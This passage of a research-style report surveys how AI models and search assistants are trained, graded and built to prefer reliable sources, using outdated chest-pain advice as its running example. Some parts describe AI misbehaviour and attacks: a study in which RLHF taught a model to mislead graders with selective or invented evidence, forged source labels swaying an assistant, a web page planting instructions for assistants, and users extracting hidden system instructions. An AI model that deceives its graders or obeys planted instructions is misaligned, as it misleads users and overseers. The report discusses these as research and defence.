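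Steering could help with advice that depends on where someone lives. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency releases census numbers, naming first one country and then another in the prompt, and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times. It did for 24.1% of 1,700 pairs in a model with 3 billion parameters, and for 21.4% in an otherwise identical model trained without labels and given the same prompts. Most of the benefit therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, and training with labels added 2.7 percentage points. The gain from labels was 1.7 points for a model a third of the size.

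In a separate comparison of how well models predicted news text, using only the web address as a label worked nearly as well as using all three labels. But when Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training text, predictions for that continent got worse whatever labels they supplied.

None of this shows that a model treats one source as more reliable than another. A model that writes like 4chan after a 4chan label has learned what people post there, but this training doesn't teach it to reject those posts. If a developer put nhs.uk in front of every medical question, the model would imitate the NHS as well as it could, and its answers could include the 15-minute rule from the old page.

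### Believing reliable sources more

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that a model can learn whom to believe. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on statements linking aliases to names, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two tags, which, like the aliases, were random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, the model might read after the first tag that xyz was Cleopatra and, in an answer elsewhere, that xyz was a queen. In the second stage, the model read statements about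 new aliases, with both tags but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the statement had carried the first tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Since the tags were random, the model could only have learned their reliability from the first stage.

This goes further than steering, because the test questions contained no tags. The label changed what the model learned as true during training.

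The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the occasional false statements that carried it more than the true statements that carried the bad tag, even though other training text contradicted the false ones. A developer who wants a model to defer to authorities would welcome its reliance on the good tag, but should worry that this reliance persisted despite contrary evidence. A model that had learned to rely on pediatric academies in this way might have kept their advice against peanuts even after training on the evidence that refuted it.

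When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. The effect also weakened as the model processed more examples at a time, although its general performance fell too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data and leave a test on realistic training text to future work.

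Li and colleagues studied how a model comes to favour a source. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, additional biographies with no named source agreed with one group more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's version of facts about other people, for whom there was no additional evidence. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, it showed almost no preference. The same method could reverse an existing preference for newspapers over novels, when nine training texts supported the novel-style version of a fact for every one that supported the newspaper version.

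A source therefore gains credibility with the model by agreeing with the majority. This usually works, but fails when an authority corrects a common error. When the NHS first dropped the 15-minute rule, its new page contradicted every reprint of the old one. A model that learned credibility from agreement alone could have rated the NHS as less credible because of this correction. Many sites that repeat one another could also gain credibility, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories might benefit in this way.

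Evidence from real websites is much weaker. Gao and colleagues' labelled model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for the unlabelled one. Faster learning could explain nearly all of the gain, since an unlabelled model trained on 50% more text scored 37.8%, so the result is little evidence that the labelled model relied more on accurate sites. A better test would train a model on labelled pages from the NHS and from supplement shops that contradict each other, then ask it medical questions without naming either source.

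### Citing from memory

Labels might also let a model name the document it learned a fact from, without searching. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite identifiers. They tested whether it could cite documents from the other half.

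Success depended on where the identifier went. Placing it once, at the start or end of the document, worked badly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better, with the model answering 88.8% of questions correctly and its first choice of citation being right for 47.3% of those answers. But the repetition made the training text about 80% longer. An alternative that added less text was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

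The choice of identifier also affects how often a model cites correctly. Random eight-digit numbers reduced correct citations to 39.8%. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) found that ordinary titles worked well, and suggests this is because they summarise the document and read like normal text. Codes might work better for collections with too many titles for a model to memorise.

Even the best of these results would be poor for medical advice, since more than half of the citations pointed to the wrong document. The task was also easier than real life in one respect, because each fact came from a single document. Text such as the 15-minute rule is often copied, so a model could cite a reprint and be technically right. Citing a source from memory is different from preferring a good one. Khalifa and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, mainly to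 save money, which would also usefully prevent the model from citing anything else.

### Practical choices

A developer who wants labels for authority should probably start with the full web address, which is free and did best in the comparison of labels. The address doesn't include the date, but Mukherjee and colleagues suggest publication dates as another label, which might help a model tell the old NHS page from the new one. A developer could also use a reliability rating, such as a NewsGuard score. The results for quality scores suggest keeping the exact number instead of rounding it to a few levels, but those scores measured educational value, so the results are only a rough guide. Adding more labels doesn't necessarily help. In the *Beyond URLs* experiments, a model given both the address and a detailed quality score did no better than one given neither.

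Li and colleagues found that a model learned to tell two groups of newspapers apart when their names came at the start of the text, but not at the end. To cite sources from memory, however, a model needs the identifier later in the document. A developer who wants both abilities might have to label each document twice, which nobody in these studies tried.

Labels also have to stay attached to the right text. To save computing time, developers often pack several documents into one training sequence. Unless they block attention between documents, the model can link the NHS's label to a forum post that comes next. Khalifa and colleagues found that this made models much worse at citing sources. A similar problem arises when long documents are split, because only the first part would carry the label. Both studies by Fan's group therefore repeat the label at the start of every part.

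Most users will never type a label, so the model has to work without one. When Gao and colleagues labelled all the training text, the average score without a label fell from 55.7% to 50.3%. They solved this by using unlabelled text at the end of training, and found that about 10% to 20% of the run was the right amount. Mixing in 10% unlabelled text from the beginning gave 56.4%, slightly less than the 56.7% from using it only at the end. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi preferred the mixture because it lets developers use the model at any point in training. They also tried ending with unlabelled text and found no benefit, possibly because their data, model and testing software differed from Gao's.

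Labelling only the biggest sites works less well. Gao and colleagues kept the labels of the most common 0.2% of domains, which supplied 42% of the text, and marked the rest "unknown". The resulting model scored 56.4%. The lost labels could matter more for authority than they did for this score, because a small specialist clinic would have the same label as every obscure supplement shop.

Forged labels are a serious weakness when people use the model. Gao and colleagues put invented web addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, in front of test questions, and their labelled model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. A model cannot check whether text that follows nhs.uk came from the NHS. If an assistant read a web page that began with a fake label, the label could influence what the assistant wrote next. Developers can reduce this risk by enclosing genuine labels in special tokens, as Fan's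 group did, and removing those tokens from anything a user or website supplies.

Forging a label is harder during training, because the label comes from the crawler's records and a spammer can't publish on the NHS's site without breaking into it. But someone could buy a respected domain after its owner gave it up, and the new pages would get whatever credibility the model had learned to attach to the old ones.

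None of this research describes a leading laboratory using source labels to make a commercial model rely on authoritative publishers. Allen-Zhu worked at Meta, but he and Li present domain labels as a proposal, not as Meta's practice. Meta's Galactica, a 2022 model for science, learned to predict the citations in scientific papers, which is closer to citing from memory than to weighing authority. Companies disclose so little about their training data that one of them could be using labels without outsiders knowing. The published experiments also stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much labels would help a leading model, which learns from far more text and may already infer much about where that text came from.

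## Fine-tuning assistants to prefer reliable sources

Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on the NHS over a supplement shop, if the example answers draw on good sources or the people who compare answers prefer ones that do. Source labels may help the model tell the two apart, but they don't teach it which to rely on. People can't grade every answer the assistant writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the graders' choices. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning. If the graders ignore an answer's sources, the reward model's scores probably won't depend on them either.

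### Instructions to the first graders

In one of the first large experiments of this kind, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that used Bing. The model could search, follow links and save quotations before writing an answer with references. People provided about 6,000 demonstrations of this process and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers.

OpenAI told graders to rate the trustworthiness of each answer's references, then mark how well those references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if it was "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". Graders did not have to do their own research, because OpenAI thought this would be difficult and subjective. When they chose the better answer, their first priority was whether either answer contained unsupported information.

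The model was trained on little of this detail. For most of the project, graders had to rate trustworthiness only 10% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also trained the reward model only on the final choice between two answers, so an unreliable reference affected training only if it changed a grader's overall preference. The finished model gave true answers to 75% of the questions in TruthfulQA, more than GPT-3 did, but it sometimes quoted very poor sources. In one answer it said that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

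DeepMind's GopherCite answers questions with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues asked graders whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". But they also told graders to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct" and not to use Google Search.

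The grading screen showed a page's title but not its address. The NHS and Ireland's HSE both call their page *Chest pain*, so a grader could not have used the title to tell the current advice from the outdated 15-minute rule. A separate test compared the finished model's answers with answers from Reddit. Graders in that test could consider how reliable a page seemed from its address or title, but their judgments were not used to train the model.

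Six months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could decide whether to search the internet. Before seeing any answers, graders said whether the chatbot should search. For each answer with evidence, which was a short extract from one search result, they then said whether "the evidence convinces you that the answer is correct".

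Sparrow also had 23 rules, including rules against giving medical, legal or financial advice. Graders tried to make Sparrow break the rules. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of the rules on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow often found convincing search results on medical and financial topics, and the researchers had not blocked forums. They had also collected less data on these rules. Many of the people comparing answers had never worked with the rules, so they may have preferred answers that broke them.

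These procedures differ from the one Google gives its search raters:

| | Google's search raters | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do high stakes change the task? | Yes, YMYL pages face a stricter standard | No step for this | No | Rules limit medical, legal and financial advice |
| Do graders look beyond the page? | Yes, in every Page Quality task | Optional | No, the instructions rule it out | They judge the extract on screen |
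| How do they judge the source? | By its reputation and expertise on the topic | By rating each reference's trustworthiness | By assuming Wikipedia is correct | By whether the extract convinces them |

Sparrow's rules come closest to taking a question's stakes into account, but they govern what the chatbot may tell people, not which sources it may use. Training it to follow a rule against medical advice can't make it prefer a cardiology society as a source when it does answer a medical question.

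The developers kept the task narrow for practical reasons. A WebGPT comparison already took about ten minutes, and graders agreed only 73% of the time. Researching every publisher's reputation would have taken much longer. Nakano and colleagues also argue that people can judge whether a source supports a claim more consistently than whether the claim is true. A developer today could avoid most of the extra work by looking up each site's reliability score in advance and showing it to the grader.

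Graders of general chatbots may get even looser instructions. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) tells them to choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Someone with no medical training could easily find the 15-minute rule more useful than the NHS's current advice, because the rule gives a definite number.

### Support from a source and support from a good source

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning used for AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that writes answers. According to Google, the training rewards the model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and are "backed up by inputs". It also encourages the model to retrieve further facts from sources such as Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things.

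This should make the model invent fewer claims, but an unreliable page can fully support a false one. If the model retrieves AXA Health's page and repeats the 15-minute rule, the claim counts as supported. Also rewarding likely accuracy might help if the model knows the rule is out of date. But if it learned the rule from dozens of reprints, both parts of the reward could favour the same mistake.

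Google relies on its search ranking to supply good inputs. It says that AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, have "an even higher bar" for showing support from trustworthy sources on YMYL topics, but doesn't say this about the reward in AI Mode. It warns that if most information on the web takes one view of a topic, AI Mode's answers may reflect the imbalance.

GopherCite shows that an answer can be supported by a quoted source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, graders found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a model that must always quote something has trouble correcting such a claim, because few people write that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to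 draw out false answers, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

A developer could multiply the reward for each supported claim by a score for its source. If the NHS had a score of 0.95 and a supplement shop 0.2, a reward of 1 would become 0.95 for a claim supported by the NHS and 0.2 for one supported equally clearly by the shop. This would reward the model for finding the better source. It would do little to steer the model away from the HSE's outdated page, which would have nearly the same score as the NHS's.

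### Published rules for assistants

AI companies also publish general rules for their assistants' behaviour and use them in training. In the 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those supported by reliable sources. The models have to work out for themselves which sources are reliable. OpenAI also asks them to be more cautious and to state uncertainty more clearly when a mistake could do serious harm, but this mainly affects how they word their answers.

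The *Model Spec* also uses "authority" to mean the right to give the assistant instructions, which web pages don't have by default. If the NHS's page contained a line telling assistants to recommend a particular clinic, the assistant should treat that line as information about the page, not as an order. It could still accept the page's advice on chest pain.

Anthropic addresses source quality more directly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites, but says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. It also wants Claude to base its confidence on the evidence, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

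This goes further than Google's instructions to search raters, which tell them to look for consistency with expert consensus. It might have helped in 2005 with the American Academy of Pediatrics' poorly supported advice on peanuts. But official bodies are right far more often than wrong, and a model that overrates its own reading of a few studies could give dangerous advice. Anthropic is asking for a difficult judgement that few graders could check.

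Instructions given to an assistant after training can be more specific. Anthropic publishes the general instructions for its Claude apps, but in May 2025 users extracted its unpublished instructions for web search. In these, Anthropic told Claude to prefer original sources, such as peer-reviewed papers and government sites, and to skip forums unless they were especially relevant. Such instructions may achieve little without training to support them, since listing trusted domains in a model's instructions had little effect in the Icelandic study.

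Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app come closest to its Your Money or Your Life (YMYL) standard for search. They say that Gemini should not produce inaccurate information that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, including medical claims that contradict scientific or medical consensus. Unlike the search raters' manual, they apply to what the assistant writes, regardless of who first published the information.

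### Training on documents marked by credibility

Developers can also train a model directly to use credibility ratings. Pan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They collect questions, each with documents that a search might return, and label each document's credibility as high, medium or low. They then give a language model the labelled documents and the correct answer, and ask it to write an explanation that relies on the more credible documents. Finally, they fine-tune a smaller model on these explanations.

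After this training, the model receives new questions with marked documents and has to use the marks in the same way. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it answered more accurately than models using ordinary retrieval and was more robust as the number of misleading documents increased. A model trained this way could give more weight to the NHS's page, marked "high", than to a supplement shop's, marked "low".

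The method teaches a model to act on credibility marks, but the developer has to supply them. If the marks are wrong, a model trained to follow them could be less accurate than one that ignores them. Pan and colleagues use "credibility" broadly, to cover a document's relevance and date as well as the trustworthiness of its source, so a good result on their tests doesn't show how much source authority contributed.

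Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, acknowledge that manual marks improve answers but consider them too expensive to produce at scale. They calculate scores from how closely the retrieved documents agree. The program converts the documents into embeddings and measures the squared distance between each pair. It assumes that an ideal true document lies close to most of the others. For three documents A, B and C, it estimates A's distance from the truth and converts it into a score:

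A's distance from the truth = ½ × (distance AB + distance AC − distance BC)

A's credibility = 1 ÷ A's distance from the truth

Suppose A is the NHS's current page and B and C are reprints of the old one, with B and C 1 apart and each 9 from A. The current page's estimated distance from the truth is ½ × (9 + 9 − 1) = 8.5, so its credibility is about 0.12. Each reprint has a distance of ½ × (1 + 9 − 9) = 0.5 and a credibility of 2. The program would rate the outdated reprints about 17 times as credible as the NHS's correction.

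Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, though they expect this to be rare. The scores often helped on ordinary factual questions. On one set of questions that require several documents, adding the scores to the prompt raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 43% to 50%. The same approach lowered the accuracy of another model, Gemma 7B, from 26.6% to 22.6%. They did not fine-tune either model to use the scores.

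### Learning when to use memory, documents or neither

An assistant also has to decide what to do when its documents don't contain the answer. In *ERA* (2026), Shin, Cha and colleagues fine-tune a model to use its memory, use the documents or decline to answer. They first sort questions into four groups, based on whether the model already knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. To test the model's knowledge, they ask it each question several times without documents and check how often it is right. GPT-4o then judges whether the passages contain the answer.

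| Does the model know? | Do the documents contain the answer? | Response to encourage | Responses to discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | Errors caused by the documents, "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | Wrong answers, "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even a correct guess |

Training then makes the encouraged responses more likely and the discouraged ones less likely. What is new in ERA is that it gives extra weight to some of these examples. It adds two small components to the model, which both estimate the group a question belongs to. One sees only the question, and the other also sees the documents. Each produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each group, which the program converts into beliefs and a remaining uncertainty:

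belief in a group = evidence for it ÷ (total evidence + 4)

uncertainty = 4 ÷ (total evidence + 4)

With 12 units of evidence for one group and none for the others, the belief in that group is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75, and the uncertainty is 0.25. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. An ordinary classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so its output has no separate value for a lack of evidence.

The program next merges the groups into two, according to whether the documents contain the answer ("supported") or not ("unsupported"). It measures how strongly the components disagree and uses the result to weight the example:

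conflict = (supported, question only × unsupported, with documents) + (unsupported, question only × supported, with documents)

weight = 1 + γ × conflict × (1 − uncertainty with documents)

Suppose the component that receives only the question assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", while the one that receives the documents assigns 0.1 and 0.8. The conflict is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. The second component's uncertainty is 0.1, so with γ set to 1 the example gets a weight of about 1.51. If that uncertainty were very high, the weight would stay close to 1. Training therefore gives the most weight to examples where the documents clearly contradict the prediction made from the question alone.

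Shin and colleagues rate the quality of both answers and decisions to decline in a single score from 0 to 1. With Qwen3-8B, ERA scored 0.545, compared with 0.465 for the best earlier method they tested. With Llama 3.1-8B, it scored 0.604, compared with 0.524. But when neither the model nor the documents had the answer, the Qwen version declined only 41% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier method. Its higher score came mostly from answering more questions correctly. The Llama version declined 76% of the time on such questions, which would be much safer for a medical assistant.

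Evidence-based Reliability Alignment (ERA) counts a passage as reliable if it contains the answer that the researchers consider correct. It does not teach a model which publishers are reliable. The passages in the main tests all came from Wikipedia, so the model had no publishers to compare. If the researchers' answer key contained the 15-minute rule, ERA would train the model to accept the HSE's page and treat the NHS's as noise.

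### Grading the answer by physicians' criteria

Developers can avoid judging sources altogether by having experts judge the answers. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion describes something a good or bad response might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a response meets. The response's score is the total of those points divided by the maximum possible.

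These invented criteria for a question about sudden chest pain show how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Points | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | No |
| Lists other warning signs of a heart attack | 6 | Yes |
| Gives the right emergency number for the user's country | 4 | Yes |
| Tells the user to wait to see if the pain passes | −8 | Yes |

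The response gets 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 20, or 10%. A grader who checked only fluency and support might have rated it much higher, particularly if the response quoted the old NHS page.

Developers can also train models with criteria like those in HealthBench, which OpenAI created as a test. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for meeting criteria that language models had written with expert answers as a guide. On HealthBench questions, it scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on simple overall ratings. This suggests that developers can train models to give better medical answers without rating every medical website.

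Google's search raters could give correct emergency advice on an anonymous blog the Lowest rating, but an assistant that repeated that advice could get full marks under HealthBench. The HealthBench score does not depend on where the assistant found its facts, except when a physician has written a criterion that rewards naming a guideline.

Grading answers against physicians' criteria is fair to a small site with good advice, and it tests what the user will read. But it still depends on the authority of the physicians who write the criteria. A physician who had missed the NHS's revision could award points for the 15-minute rule. The criteria also cover only particular conversations, so an assistant could learn to answer those well and still choose poor sources for a rare disease that none of them covered. A developer could use physicians' criteria for common, dangerous questions and source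 scores for the rest.

### Graders who reward the look of authority

Both people and models can rate an answer as reliable because it looks reliable, even when it isn't. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that graders noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. A model trained on such grades could learn to sound certain. This is especially harmful in medicine, where a good answer often has to express uncertainty.

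*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing assistants that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adding fake references to an answer could also sway language models acting as graders.

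In 2021, Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. They also recognised that their training encouraged the model to pick references that graders would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence. For example, on a question about a disputed treatment, the model could earn a high grade by quoting the one favourable trial, published in a respectable journal, and leaving out five unfavourable ones.

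Wen and colleagues (2024) observed something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about long texts, and graders had only a few minutes to check each answer. Training made the model more convincing but no more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that graders approved rose by about 24 percentage points. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, although the researchers had not asked it to deceive anyone.

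Giving graders more time or a reliability score for each source would help, but neither would reveal the five missing trials. Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that the grader sees each side's best sources. For chest pain, one model might quote the HSE's 15-minute rule and another might quote the NHS's newer page, and a grader with no medical training could compare the dates.

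## Ranking and restricting sources at retrieval

An assistant can compare the dates on two pages about chest pain only if its search returns both. Most assistants base their answers on a small number of pages or extracts, so a builder can change the answer by changing which ones reach the model.

### From a question to a citation

When someone types "Dad's chest has felt tight since lunch, should we go to hospital?", an assistant that searches the web typically goes through five steps, and its builder can favour reliable sources at each one.

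| Step | What happens | How a builder can favour reliable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | The model turns the message into one or more search queries | Mark the question as high-stakes; add a word such as "guideline" |
| Candidate search | A search index returns pages that match each query | Search only certain sites, or add a medical collection |
| Reranking | A second program scores the candidates more carefully | Combine relevance with a reliability score |
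| Selection | The system passes the best pages, or extracts from them, to the model | Set a minimum reliability; keep the publisher and date with each extract |
| Citation | The assistant links its claims to pages | Link to the original publisher, not a reprint |

Google calls the use of several related queries "query fan-out". *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, its guide for site owners, gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to separate searches for herbicides and chemical-free ways to remove weeds. For the father's tight chest, a model might search for "heartburn or heart attack" and "home remedies for chest tightness". The second query would bring up pages from supplement shops. A system that judged the stakes of each query separately might also treat that query as casual, so a builder should judge the stakes of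 the original message and apply the result to every query.

Reranking can't promote a page that the candidate search didn't return. Selecting extracts from a page can also discard the evidence a model needs to judge it. An extract from the HSE's page could include the 15-minute rule but not the page's review date, and an extract from a forum post could omit the author's admission that they have no medical training.

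Adding a citation after the answer is written does not improve the advice. If a model wrote its answer from AXA Health's page and then linked to the NHS, the reader would get the old rule attributed to a more trustworthy source. Good citations do make answers easier to check. In Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, the preview of a link about passport renewal shows the US Department of State's name, so a reader can identify the publisher without opening the page.

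### Google's three products

Google's most specific promise, made in a March 2025 document, is an "even higher bar" for sources on YMYL queries in AI Overviews, but the document doesn't define the bar. Google might require better sources before it shows an overview at all, or choose more strictly among the sources within one. For many YMYL queries, the overview also tells people when to seek expert advice or check the information. Google tries not to show overviews for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and may omit them when accuracy depends on events of the last few minutes.

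Google has since described how it produces AI Overviews in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google starts with its ranked search results, checks that they fit the query, and gives the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. It then writes a response and links to pages that support it. Google chooses which links to display by balancing relevance and quality signals from its search ranking against a clear layout and diverse sources.

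Google's ordinary ranking gives authority more weight on YMYL topics, so AI Overviews should inherit some of that preference even if Google adds nothing extra. The effect on the links in an Overview is less certain, because a page could appear there partly to add variety, and a reader couldn't tell it from one that Google chose for its quality.

AI Mode searches more widely, sending out many queries at once and drawing on other data, such as shopping listings and Google's Knowledge Graph. Google warned in 2025 that AI Mode would probably show different links from AI Overviews for the same query because it used more advanced models and different techniques. Google made a more general promise for AI Mode, then an experiment, that it would rely on the company's core ranking systems and show ordinary web results when confidence in an answer was low.

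The Gemini app works differently. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than full Search and returns an abbreviated, lower-quality ranking. FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, the ranking model that Google trains partly on raters' scores. The court didn't say whether FastSearch also uses the quality score that includes PageRank. If it doesn't, the app could find pages that closely match a question about chest pain and still be worse than Search at telling a cardiology society from a wellness blog. The YMYL promise may therefore not cover the app. AI Overviews also use a custom Gemini model, and the court's finding doesn't settle whether they rely on FastSearch, but according to Google's newer description, they start from ranked search results.

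Google also sells grounding to other companies through Vertex AI, one of its cloud services. Customers receive information from the results but not FastSearch's ranked list, so a hospital that built an assistant this way couldn't rerank the results by its own view of medical authority.

### What other companies disclose

OpenAI says on its help page *Publishers and Developers* that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search. Publishers who want ChatGPT to summarise their content must not block OpenAI's search crawler. A supplement shop can meet that condition as easily as the NHS, so a site's presence in the results doesn't show that OpenAI considers it an authority.

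ChatGPT can also switch where it gets its search results without the user knowing. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports on analyses by Chris Green and Suganthan Mohanadasan, who found internal labels for several sources of search results. Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and captured 9,946 completed searches. One source, labelled "Labrador", was the primary one in 88.1% of cases, and most prompts stayed with a single source. When ChatGPT switched to another, its citations changed. A health agency could therefore gain or lose citations even if its reputation and pages stayed the same.

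When Microsoft's Copilot grounds an answer on Bing's results, it inherits any preference for authority in Bing's ranking. The court found that Microsoft grounds only some queries this way.

The search instructions that users extracted from Claude tell the model to prefer original sources over forums. The model applies this preference through its own judgement rather than through a score in the search engine.

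Shevelenko, a Perplexity executive, testified in the antitrust case about how the company answers users' questions. Perplexity runs a search, identifies relevant "high-quality sources", retrieves snippets, ranks them, and has language models write an answer with citations. It therefore selects sources for quality before the model starts writing, which is the right time to do it. But the testimony, as the court summarises it, doesn't cover how Perplexity recognises a high-quality source or whether it checks sources more carefully for medical questions.

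These accounts describe the order of the steps better than how much weight the steps give to authority, so a builder who wants to know that weight has to set it themselves.

### Adding reliability to relevance

A reliability prior is a score that a builder gives a source before considering what a particular document says. The simplest way to use it is in a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × reliability

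Relevance and reliability both run from 0 to 1, and w is the share of the score that depends on reliability. Suppose the search about the father's chest returns three pages: a supplement shop's article that echoes the question closely, a cardiology guideline in more technical language, and a health ministry's page about hospital visiting hours. With invented scores, the ranking changes like this:

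| Page | Relevance | Reliability | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement shop | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.820 | 0.758 | 0.696 | 0.572 |
| Cardiology guideline | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| Visiting hours | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.510 | 0.620 |

A more reliable page overtakes a more relevant one when w passes this value:

w = gap in relevance ÷ (gap in relevance + gap in reliability)

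For the guideline and the shop, that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.75), or about 0.10. A small weight is enough because the two pages are almost equally relevant, but the guideline is much more reliable. For the visiting hours and the shop, it is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.75), or about 0.36. Above that weight, the ministry's visiting-hours page ranks second, although it is useless to the family. It never overtakes the guideline, which is just as reliable and more relevant. But a model usually receives several pages, and each useless page takes the place of a better one.

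Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a different formula, which multiplies the two scores:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Similarity measures how close the document's meaning is to the question's. The researchers used their own judgement to set a prior for each type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for an organisation's report, 0.50 for a blog, 0.40 for posts by users, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for text written by AI.

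Multiplication gives an irrelevant page a score of zero however official it is, whereas the weighted average would still give it some credit. But multiplication can penalise weak sources very heavily. With the scores in the invented example, the guideline would get 0.703, the visiting hours page 0.380 and the shop 0.164, so the visiting hours page would rank above the shop despite being off-topic. Because there is no w to reduce, a builder can soften the effect only by moving the priors closer together.

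The experiment used 120 health documents, ten of which the researchers had written to sound relevant while making false or misleading claims. For each of ten questions, the program fetched the 15 documents most similar to the question, rescored them and kept five. It fetched more than five because reordering only five wouldn't have changed which ones the model received.

With the priors, relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 places, up from 24. The researchers defined relevance by topic, and a prior contains no information about topic, so the improvement probably came from on-topic documents in this small collection tending to come from highly rated types of source. A builder couldn't count on that pattern on the open web, where supplement shops often write about chest pain.

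The planted documents are a better test of whether priors protect users, and the priors reduced their share only slightly, from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. The small gain is surprising, because a user's post with a prior of 0.40 would need to be about 2.4 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it. The pool of 15 may often have contained too few well-rated documents to fill five places. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon attribute the two worse results to the mix of documents on those topics. With ten questions and no significance test, the differences could also be due to chance.

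The gap between the best and worst priors mattered more than their exact values. On four of the questions, relevant documents filled 10 of 20 places without priors, 11 when the priors differed by at most 0.25, and 16 when they differed by up to 0.65. Widening the gap to 0.89 added no more relevant documents.

One optional feature shows how a sensible idea can help a dishonest publisher. It raises a document's prior according to the priors of its three nearest neighbours in meaning:

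new prior = old prior + 0.10 × the sum of (similarity to neighbour × neighbour's prior)

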